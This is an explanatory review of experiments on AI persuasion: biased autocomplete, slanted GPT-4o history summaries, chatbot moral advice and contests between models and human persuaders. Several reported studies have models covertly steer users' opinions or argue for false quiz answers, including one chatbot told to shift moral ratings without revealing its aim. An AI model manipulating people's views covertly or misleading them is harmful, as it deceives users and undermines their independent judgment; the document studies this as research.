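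Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a determined persuader could achieve by using a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most favourable combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed with the model's position, it was 26.5. Those conversations also contained more inaccurate claims. These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and it is hard to predict how their successors would perform because size was weakly related to persuasion among companies' own models.

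### Influence that nobody requested

The models in these experiments argued openly for a position. But many people use a model to finish a sentence or look something up, and it can influence their opinions then too.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University and his colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that suggested the next few words as they typed, and its suggestions favoured one answer. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that answer, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

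A larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, after circulating as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested issues, including the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions, as Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had deliberately biased the autocomplete assistant towards one side. In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side, and most did not realise the suggestions had influenced them.

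Part of the shift may come from people accepting a suggestion to save effort and then adjusting their opinion to match what they have written. But attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American. Exposure to arguments for one side may also contribute, but the assistant had more influence than similar suggestions shown as static text, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The timing may matter, because someone who is working out what to write may be more open to a half-sentence than someone who is only reading the same words.

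Warning people that the assistant was biased did not help, whether the warning came before or after the task. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that their attitudes still shifted. By contrast, disclosing a model's persuasive intent reduced its effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A general warning about bias may be hard to apply to suggestions a few words long that each look reasonable. It also leaves people to guess which way the bias runs and how much to correct for it.

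The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news digest from Particle.news, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a 1–5 scale. That would be about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, similar to the shift from a persuasive dialogue, but the figure is second-hand and only weakly supports the comparison.

### When the default answer has a slant

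In the writing experiments, the assistant was deliberately given a slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a model could shift opinions when nobody had asked it to take a side. They call a slant in a model's ordinary output "latent bias" and one that comes from a user's instructions "prompting bias".

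The study's 1,912 American participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 by the Third World Liberation Front, which campaigned for university courses on the history and culture of students of colour. One group read text from Wikipedia. Another read summaries that GPT-4o wrote when told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read versions that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write with a liberal or a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in emphasis and tone.

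Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Approximate difference on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
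| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +5 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −3 |

The default summary therefore had nearly half the effect of one written to favour the liberal side. In further tests, GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

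The evidence for the default effect is weaker than for the deliberate framings. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect. These results partly conflict with the effect found in the whole sample. The effect is most likely real but too small to detect in a third of the sample, though the overall result could also be partly chance. A replication with more events would help to settle this.

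GPT-4o's account left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but the comparison doesn't establish which account was fairer, or whether either was fair. A reader who thinks Wikipedia underplays the workers' grievances could regard the model's version as a correction. The experiment also used only one model and two events, so it doesn't show that other models lean the same way.

### Why some opinions move further than others

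To compare these effects fairly, we need to look at people who initially opposed the position the model argued for, because people who already agree have little room to move. Among these opponents, models shifted likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, likely Trump voters by 3.9, Canadian and Polish voters by about 10, and British participants by 15.2 on policy issues.

People's prior knowledge may explain much of this. Suppose that someone rates a candidate at 20, that the model's case taken alone would justify a rating of 90, and that the person already has *k* times as much information as the conversation provides. If they weigh all of it equally, their rating rises by

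(90 − 20) / (*k* + 1).

The rise is 3.9 points with *k* = 17 and 10 points with *k* = 6. These numbers are invented and nobody measured *k*, but they show how the same arguments can have very different effects without anyone being stubborn or gullible. By late 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so a few more claims about him would add little. Few people have heard as much about drug legalisation or a particular planning rule.

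Party loyalty is another possible explanation. A presidential candidate carries a party label, while a ballot measure often doesn't, so the large effect in Massachusetts fits either account. The Canadian and Polish results are harder to explain by loyalty alone, since those voters were also choosing between partisan candidates. But the experiments took place in different countries and at different times, so differences other than polarisation could also explain the results. The British data can't settle the question either, because Hackenburg and colleagues removed topics that referred to individual politicians.

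Rand argued in The Star that the voter experiments contradict the usual account of motivated reasoning, in which people dismiss facts that conflict with their political identity. People who opposed a candidate did move towards the model's position, and further than supporters did. This is good evidence that partisans don't ignore unwelcome facts altogether, but weaker evidence that identity makes no difference, because supporters near the top of the scale had little room to move higher. In the history experiment, the liberal summaries moved readers of every ideology, but the conservative ones had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives.

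Unnoticed framing works under yet another set of conditions. Shu and colleagues chose events that most people knew little about, which let them measure the influence of the text itself, as PsyPost explained in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Readers had few facts to check the summary against and no obvious reason to look for a slant. But the text didn't explicitly argue for any policy, and the questions afterwards were about broader issues than the events themselves. A writing assistant is more direct because its suggestions concern the question the person is trying to answer.

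The default summaries moved opinions by about 2.5 points, close to the 2 to 3 points by which an openly partisan model increased support for Harris or Trump. The scales and topics differ too much for a precise comparison, but ordinary requests for information could influence more people than a campaign chatbot, which people would have to choose to talk to. A popular model with a consistent slant would also push all its users in the same direction, unlike rival campaigns, which can argue against each other. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* suggests that the effects could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts, but the researchers tested only a single session, so repeated exposure might instead have diminishing returns.

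## Do models change moral judgments?

A conversation that changes someone's support for a policy may have changed their values, or only their beliefs about what the policy would do. Psychologists try to isolate the moral part of a judgment with invented dilemmas that specify the facts. The best known involve a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge (or footbridge) dilemma, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

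In both cases, one person dies to save five, yet most people would pull the switch and would not push the stranger. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being, tend to accept both acts. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, object to using the stranger to stop the trolley, but their grounds for objecting to the switch are less clear.

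### Contradictory advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) is an early test of whether a chatbot can change people's moral judgments. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side. A week later they recruited 1,851 Americans and randomly gave each of them one answer to read alongside one of two dilemmas that posed this choice. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

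People were more likely to accept the sacrifice if they had read an answer in favour of it, in both dilemmas and with both supposed sources. In the bridge dilemma, the majority opinion depended on which answer people had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source may have weakened the effect in the bridge dilemma, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. In the switch dilemma, naming ChatGPT made no detectable difference.

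Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Most of them may well have been right, but the judgments participants said they would have made suggest that some were wrong. Random assignment should have made these judgments similar across the groups, but people who had read the case for the sacrifice were still more likely to say they would have favoured it anyway. Only 67% of participants thought others would have made the same judgment without advice.

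The main weakness is that the analysis included only the 767 participants (41%) who correctly identified both the advice and its source. The researchers had planned this in advance, so they couldn't choose exclusions to suit the result. But participants answered these questions after seeing the advice, so the exclusions could still bias the comparison. For example, some people might have skimmed the advice and later guessed that it agreed with their own view. Only those who guessed correctly would stay in the analysis, which would make judgments line up with the advice even if nobody had changed their mind.

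Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan and analysed all 1,814 participants, so the result doesn't depend on such a check. He also collected judgments from a separate group of 111 people who got no advice, which Krügel and colleagues had not done. In that group, 50.5% thought it right to pull the switch. Advice written by GPT-4 moved that proportion in both directions, whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from an expert on morality.

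In the bridge dilemma, however, the advice made no significant difference. Only 22.5% of people without advice thought it right to push the stranger, so an argument against pushing could lower that figure only a little, but an argument in favour could have raised it a lot. Another of Ikeda's tasks suggests that the initial unpopularity of pushing doesn't explain why the argument in favour had no significant effect. He asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man, close to the share who accepted pushing the stranger, but more people chose him when advised to. Advice to choose the woman changed little, perhaps because most people already preferred her.

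In a practical choice between 90,000 yen immediately and 100,000 yen in a year, ChatGPT's advice to wait influenced people, but its advice to take the smaller sum did not. Advice to take the smaller sum did influence them when it was attributed to an economics expert. Ikeda suggests that people may have distrusted an AI that recommended less money. He explains the bridge dilemma result by arguing that logical advice can't do much against the horror of pushing someone to their death, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to such persuasion.

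### Who reverses a judgment?

A second Japanese experiment makes that explanation less convincing. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 to judge both dilemmas. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again. Overall, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma, a difference that was not statistically significant. People therefore seemed no more resistant to arguments about pushing the stranger than to arguments about pulling the switch.

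The experiment's design may partly explain why its result differs from Ikeda's. Every participant received an argument against their own view, in person, from several ethical perspectives. An experimenter also reminded them of their first answer before showing the counterargument, which may have made them think they should reconsider.

No comparison group judged again without an argument, so the reversal rates are not persuasive effects in the sense used for the political experiments. Participants answered on a six-point scale, and a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Some people who were close to undecided would probably have crossed the middle even without an argument. No group heard the same arguments from a person either, so the results can't show whether it mattered that the arguments came from a model.

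Among older people, 39% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 41% in the bridge dilemma, compared with 23% and 32% of younger people. That difference was not quite statistically significant, though older people's ratings did move significantly further in the switch dilemma. Older people who reversed their judgment in the bridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people who find it tiring to reason through a hard case may leave some of the reasoning to the model. However, age was confounded with familiarity, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

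People who were less sure of their first answer to the switch dilemma were more likely to reverse it, and so were people who found either dilemma difficult. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted reversal. Ikeda also found that people who find decisions hard and tend to second-guess them were more likely to report that advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no difference. But he relied on people's own accounts of what they would have chosen without the advice, and the American experiment had shown such accounts to be unreliable.

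In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. They then tested what happens when the model gives advice without reasons. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises research with 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice was deontological.

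In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. One possible reason is that a factual argument depends on evidence people can't check during the conversation. A moral argument about the trolley problem contains little they need to take on trust, so they can weigh it themselves even if they doubt its source.

### Changing the principle behind many judgments

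A person who changes their answer to one dilemma may not have changed their moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for a broader shift with 20 dilemmas and two versions of GPT-4o. One version was set up to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones.

The researchers measured the shift with process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Counting how often people accept a sacrifice is not enough, because someone may accept more sacrifices either because they care more about the outcome or because they have become less reluctant to do harm. Process dissociation separates these two inclinations by using two kinds of dilemma. In ten incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better overall outcome, so utilitarian and deontological principles conflict.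 In ten congruent dilemmas, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, so both principles reject it.

The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they reject the harmful act on principle with probability *D*. This gives two equations:

Share of harmful acts rejected in congruent dilemmas = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

Share of harmful acts rejected in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − *U*) × *D*

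The utilitarian inclination, *U*, is the share rejected in congruent dilemmas minus the share rejected in incongruent dilemmas. The deontological inclination, *D*, is the share rejected in incongruent dilemmas divided by 1 − *U*.

Suppose that Anna and Ben start out with identical answers and then each talk to a model (the numbers are invented).

| | Harm rejected in congruent dilemmas | Harm rejected in incongruent dilemmas | *U* | *D* |
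|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Anna, after | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Ben, after | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.375 |

Both now accept the sacrifice in seven of the ten incongruent dilemmas, up from four, so counting acceptances would give them the same score. But Anna has become more sensitive to consequences and is as opposed to harm as before, while Ben has become less opposed to harm without becoming more sensitive to consequences, and accepts harm even where it does little good. The method fails for someone who gives the utilitarian answer every time, because *U* is then 1 and the last step divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two experiments.

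In the first experiment, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, typically in two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows the average scores, which appear to be standardised so that zero is roughly the average over the whole experiment.

| Model's principles | Inclination measured | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
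|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the inclination that matched its own principles and had no significant effect on the other. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their initial size. The deontological effect had therefore shrunk by about two fifths, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

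They also suggest that utilitarian shifts may last longer, since the fall in the deontological score after the conversation (0.23) was statistically significant and the fall in the utilitarian score (0.16) was not. But the two falls are close in size, so this is weak evidence that one kind of shift lasts longer than the other.

The experiment shows fairly clearly that a model can push a whole set of judgments in a chosen direction. It is less clear whether people adopted a new principle. The follow-up two weeks later used the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the answers they had settled on or wanted to be consistent with them. New dilemmas would have been a stricter test. The first experiment also had no comparison group that judged the dilemmas again without talking to a model.

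### Everyday wrongs

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 53 participants in Hong Kong. They judged eight everyday cases, including a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance, a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler, and a father who requires his son to become a pilot. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

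They then spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, and it answered in text. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing its aim. It was told to raise points such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role when trying to make participants stricter, and could bring up motives, pressure or missing information when trying to make them more lenient. For the other four cases, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each case again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

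The chatbot seemed to shift ratings in both directions. When it argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 at the follow-up, though that comparison included only 26 people. On a 0–100 scale, the immediate shifts were about 6 points towards leniency and 16 towards strictness. In the control conversations, the average stayed close to 5.4.

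However, the participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and picked a direction at random only when the rating was exactly 5. It therefore almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would tend to move them anyway. The control average can't reveal this drift, because it combines high ratings that would drift down with low ratings that would drift up.

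Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by splitting the control cases at a rating of 5. Immediately after the conversation, neither the high nor the low control ratings had changed significantly, and persuasion toward leniency and toward strictness had each moved ratings more than the matching control conversations. The evidence was weaker for leniency (p = 0.045) than for strictness (p = 0.008), but the analysis is a reasonable answer for the immediate effect.

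Their answer does not work for the two-week follow-up. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers took this as evidence that persuasion had lasted, independently of regression. But the same pattern would appear if the persuaded ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and stayed there, while the control ratings stayed at 7.5 and then fell to 7.0. Both groups would end at 7.0, so the effect would have vanished. To show that it had lasted, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third in both groups.

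Over the two weeks, the ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction, which the paper describes as the effects growing stronger. The change was not statistically significant, and drift towards the middle could produce it without any delayed persuasion. Randomly assigning the direction of the argument, regardless of the participant's first rating, would have avoided most of these problems.

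The chatbot had little effect on how much punishment participants wanted. An overall measure showed a modest shift right after the conversation that was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, desired punishment was significantly higher only at the follow-up, and arguments for leniency had no significant effect. This may be because the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality ratings. People can also consistently judge an act worse than before without wanting a harsher penalty.

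Participants rated the persuading chatbot and the chatty one as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues concluded that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them, but that doesn't follow, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a more direct test.

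### When the adviser changes its advice

All of these experiments gave each person advice in only one direction on any given case. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), the same adviser argued first one way and then the other. The participants were 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an assistant in command exercises. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The advice was a fixed written recommendation, so the study tests the influence of a machine adviser rather than a language model's ability to argue.

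The cadets faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million deaths. After they made a first choice, a robot or a human advised them to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost identical for the two kinds of adviser. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first choice.

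Tossell and colleagues call this a moral rebound, in which people comply at first and then reassert their own values. But the rebound followed a new recommendation, so it doesn't show that the first effect would have faded on its own. About a third of all participants finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one had, which looks more like the influence of the second recommendation than a return to an old conviction. Because everyone got the advice in the same order, the study can't show whether the cadets followed the second recommendation because it fitted their values or because it was the most recent.

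The result shows that an opposing recommendation from the same source can easily undo a shift in moral judgment. The shifts in the two-week studies may have lasted partly because nobody argued the other side in the meantime.

### From dilemmas to real controversies

In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether talking about invented dilemmas could affect views on real issues. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the 20 dilemmas with either the deontological or the utilitarian model, or to judge them alone. Compared with judging alone, talking to the deontological model raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. Talking to the utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 and had no clear effect on deontological inclination.

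Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. These included abortion rights, euthanasia, the death penalty, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The models had not discussed any of the policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclination, which reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy, as Lyu and colleagues had expected, because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

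These results are indirect effects, which are harder to interpret than a difference between groups. Each multiplies an estimate of how much the model raised people's deontological inclination by an estimate of how much their agreement with the policy differed per unit of that inclination. For abortion rights, the model raised the inclination by about 0.63 units, and each additional unit was associated with roughly 0.8 points less agreement on the seven-point scale. The product is the reported effect of −0.52, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

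Random assignment supports only the first of those estimates. Religious people, for example, may be more deontological than others and also more opposed to abortion. That would create a link between the two views, but a conversation about trolleys wouldn't make anyone more religious. The indirect effect can therefore be sizeable even if the people who talked to the model supported abortion rights just as much, on average, as the people who didn't. Comparing those two averages would be more convincing, but Lyu and colleagues rest their conclusion on the indirect effects.

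It is also odd that one moral outlook should reduce support for abortion rights, the death penalty, gun control and torture alike. Lyu and colleagues argue that deontological thinking makes people wary of doing something wrong, so they prefer to keep existing policies. A simpler possibility is that the model merely made people readier to say no. Under process dissociation, a person who calls every act in all 20 dilemmas inappropriate gets the highest possible deontological score and a utilitarian score of zero. A greater readiness to say no would therefore raise the first score, lower the second and make every new policy less popular, without changing anyone's principles.

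Larger experiments, such as those with the biased writing assistant, dealt with real controversies more directly. But they measured attitudes to policies, which can change without a change in moral judgment. For example, someone who still believes that a murderer deserves to die can turn against the death penalty because they now doubt that it deters crime.

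## Are models more persuasive than people?

Most of the experiments described so far compared a model's arguments with no argument. They show that models can persuade, but not whether a person would have done better. To find out, researchers have people and models argue for the same positions with comparable audiences. The result depends heavily on which people they choose, because a model can more easily beat someone earning a small flat fee than a trained debater who could win £1,000.

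### Rough parity up to early 2025

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) screened 112 papers available by May 2025 and combined the results of seven, which contained 12 comparisons between models and people and had 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to +0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, the average difference is half a point. The true difference could plausibly be between about 1 point in people's favour and about 2 points in the models' favour.

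Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. They considered the model, the topic, and whether the model wrote a single message or held a conversation as possible causes. None of these made a statistically significant difference when analysed alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, models' persuasiveness relative to people was 0.49 standard deviations higher in conversations than in single messages, and 0.22 standard deviations higher on health than on politics.

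But the combined analysis is fragile. It estimates six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better against people than their successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The effects of the three features are also hard to separate. All the Claude results came from conversations and all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results from single messages, while GPT-4's conversations were about politics and its messages about health, so no two of the 12 comparisons differ only in format. The British political experiments found that the same model was more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, so conversation may well help models. But people might also gain from conversation, and these seven studies can't show who gains more.

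The studies also measured different things. In both comparisons of vaccination messages, for example, readers only rated how effective the messages seemed. The analysis didn't account for who the human persuaders were or what they stood to gain by being persuasive.

### GPT-4 against online debaters and political consultants

One of the seven studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), drew a lot of attention for its findings on personal data. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. They then argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated the proposition again. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's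 gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

The researchers reported their results as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in a debate between two people without such information. The margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161%. The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time is the same result converted to a probability (1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) = 0.64), and it leaves out cases in which the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

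Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, which was not statistically significant. People who received the information did no better than people who didn't. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was also not significant (p = 0.07). The original paper had reported p = 0.04 and concluded that GPT-4 benefited from personalisation, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that figure to a calculation error. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a person without it, but not that the information was the reason. In the much larger British experiments, personal information added less than a point.

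The debate format makes these results hard to compare with other experiments, because the people being persuaded were arguing too. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, they tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Part of the model's advantage may therefore be that it prevented this shift. The human opponents also had only a few minutes for each stage and earned nothing extra for being persuasive.

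Political consultants should be harder for models to beat. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight American consultants to write messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, election rigging and the deportation of immigrants. The researchers collected 18 messages, three for and three against each position, and gave GPT-4 a nearly identical request. They then showed messages to 4,955 people, half Republicans and half Democrats.

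Averaged over the three issues, GPT-4's messages were 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants' when arguing for a position and 2.4 points more persuasive when arguing against it. Almost all of this lead came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was ahead by 4.1 points when arguing that American elections are rigged, 3.4 when arguing for deportations and 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. For left-leaning messages on the same issues, the differences were 1.5 points or less and not significant. Telling GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of the reader's party gave it no significant overall advantage.

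All eight consultants were Democrats, so half of their messages argued against what they probably believed. These messages were about as long as the others, so there is no sign that the consultants put less effort into them, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they disagreed with. Campaign professionals also often work in teams and revise material for weeks. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 matched these consultants when they wrote for their own side, and even that is based on only three messages for each position.

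### Giving people a reason to win

If human persuaders gain nothing by succeeding, a model may beat them because they aren't trying very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying people to persuade. They offered 888 people money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz that included trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

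Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. They earned money for correct answers, so Claude could raise or lower their earnings more than the human persuaders could.

| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the truth | Correct answers when the adviser argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
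| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered participants' accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no adviser, nearly twice the drop from people's misleading arguments. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12 points, about one and a half times the gain from people's truthful arguments. Participants who already get 70% of questions right have more room to get worse than to improve, so the larger effect of deception doesn't mean Claude was better at lying than at telling the truth.

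Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. There was no significant change when the persuader was human. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that results from single conversations may overstate a model's advantage over people when the listener has already seen the model get things wrong.

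A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a smaller advantage. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time. This difference was not significant, but DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans at misleading quiz takers. The follow-up had no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues used those from the first experiment and compared only the question types that appeared in both quizzes.

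Offering the human persuaders a bonus made the comparison with Claude fairer, but they were not experts and wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. They also could not search the web, while Claude could draw on what it had learned in training.

### Champions, canvassers and a persuasion tournament

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, each persuadee rated a proposed UK policy from 0 to 100 and then chatted with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes. A control group talked to a model about a non-political topic. Persuadees did not learn whether their partner was human.

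The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told all of them to concentrate on information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. They also went to considerable trouble to find strong opponents and prepare them:

- The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific workers.
- The selected laypeople had done best in a separate four-round tournament, in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks.
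- The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions.
- The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and typically had about 10,000 career conversations behind them.
- The coached debaters were 43 of the 56 elite debaters, who returned for a second attempt after studying the model that had beaten them.

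| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Notice and preparation | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
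| Coached debaters (43) | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, about 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The top four performers in every group except the random laypeople won between £250 and £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, with larger bonuses the closer they came to the models' effect. The debaters chose the ten policies, picking ones they expected to argue well.

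The models' lead over the random laypeople confirms that they now beat the kind of human opponent used in much of the earlier research. The other rows, which are more informative, show that selection, training and preparation made people considerably more persuasive. The uncoached debaters' effect was nearly twice that of the random laypeople, but still only about two thirds of the models' average effect of about 13 points.

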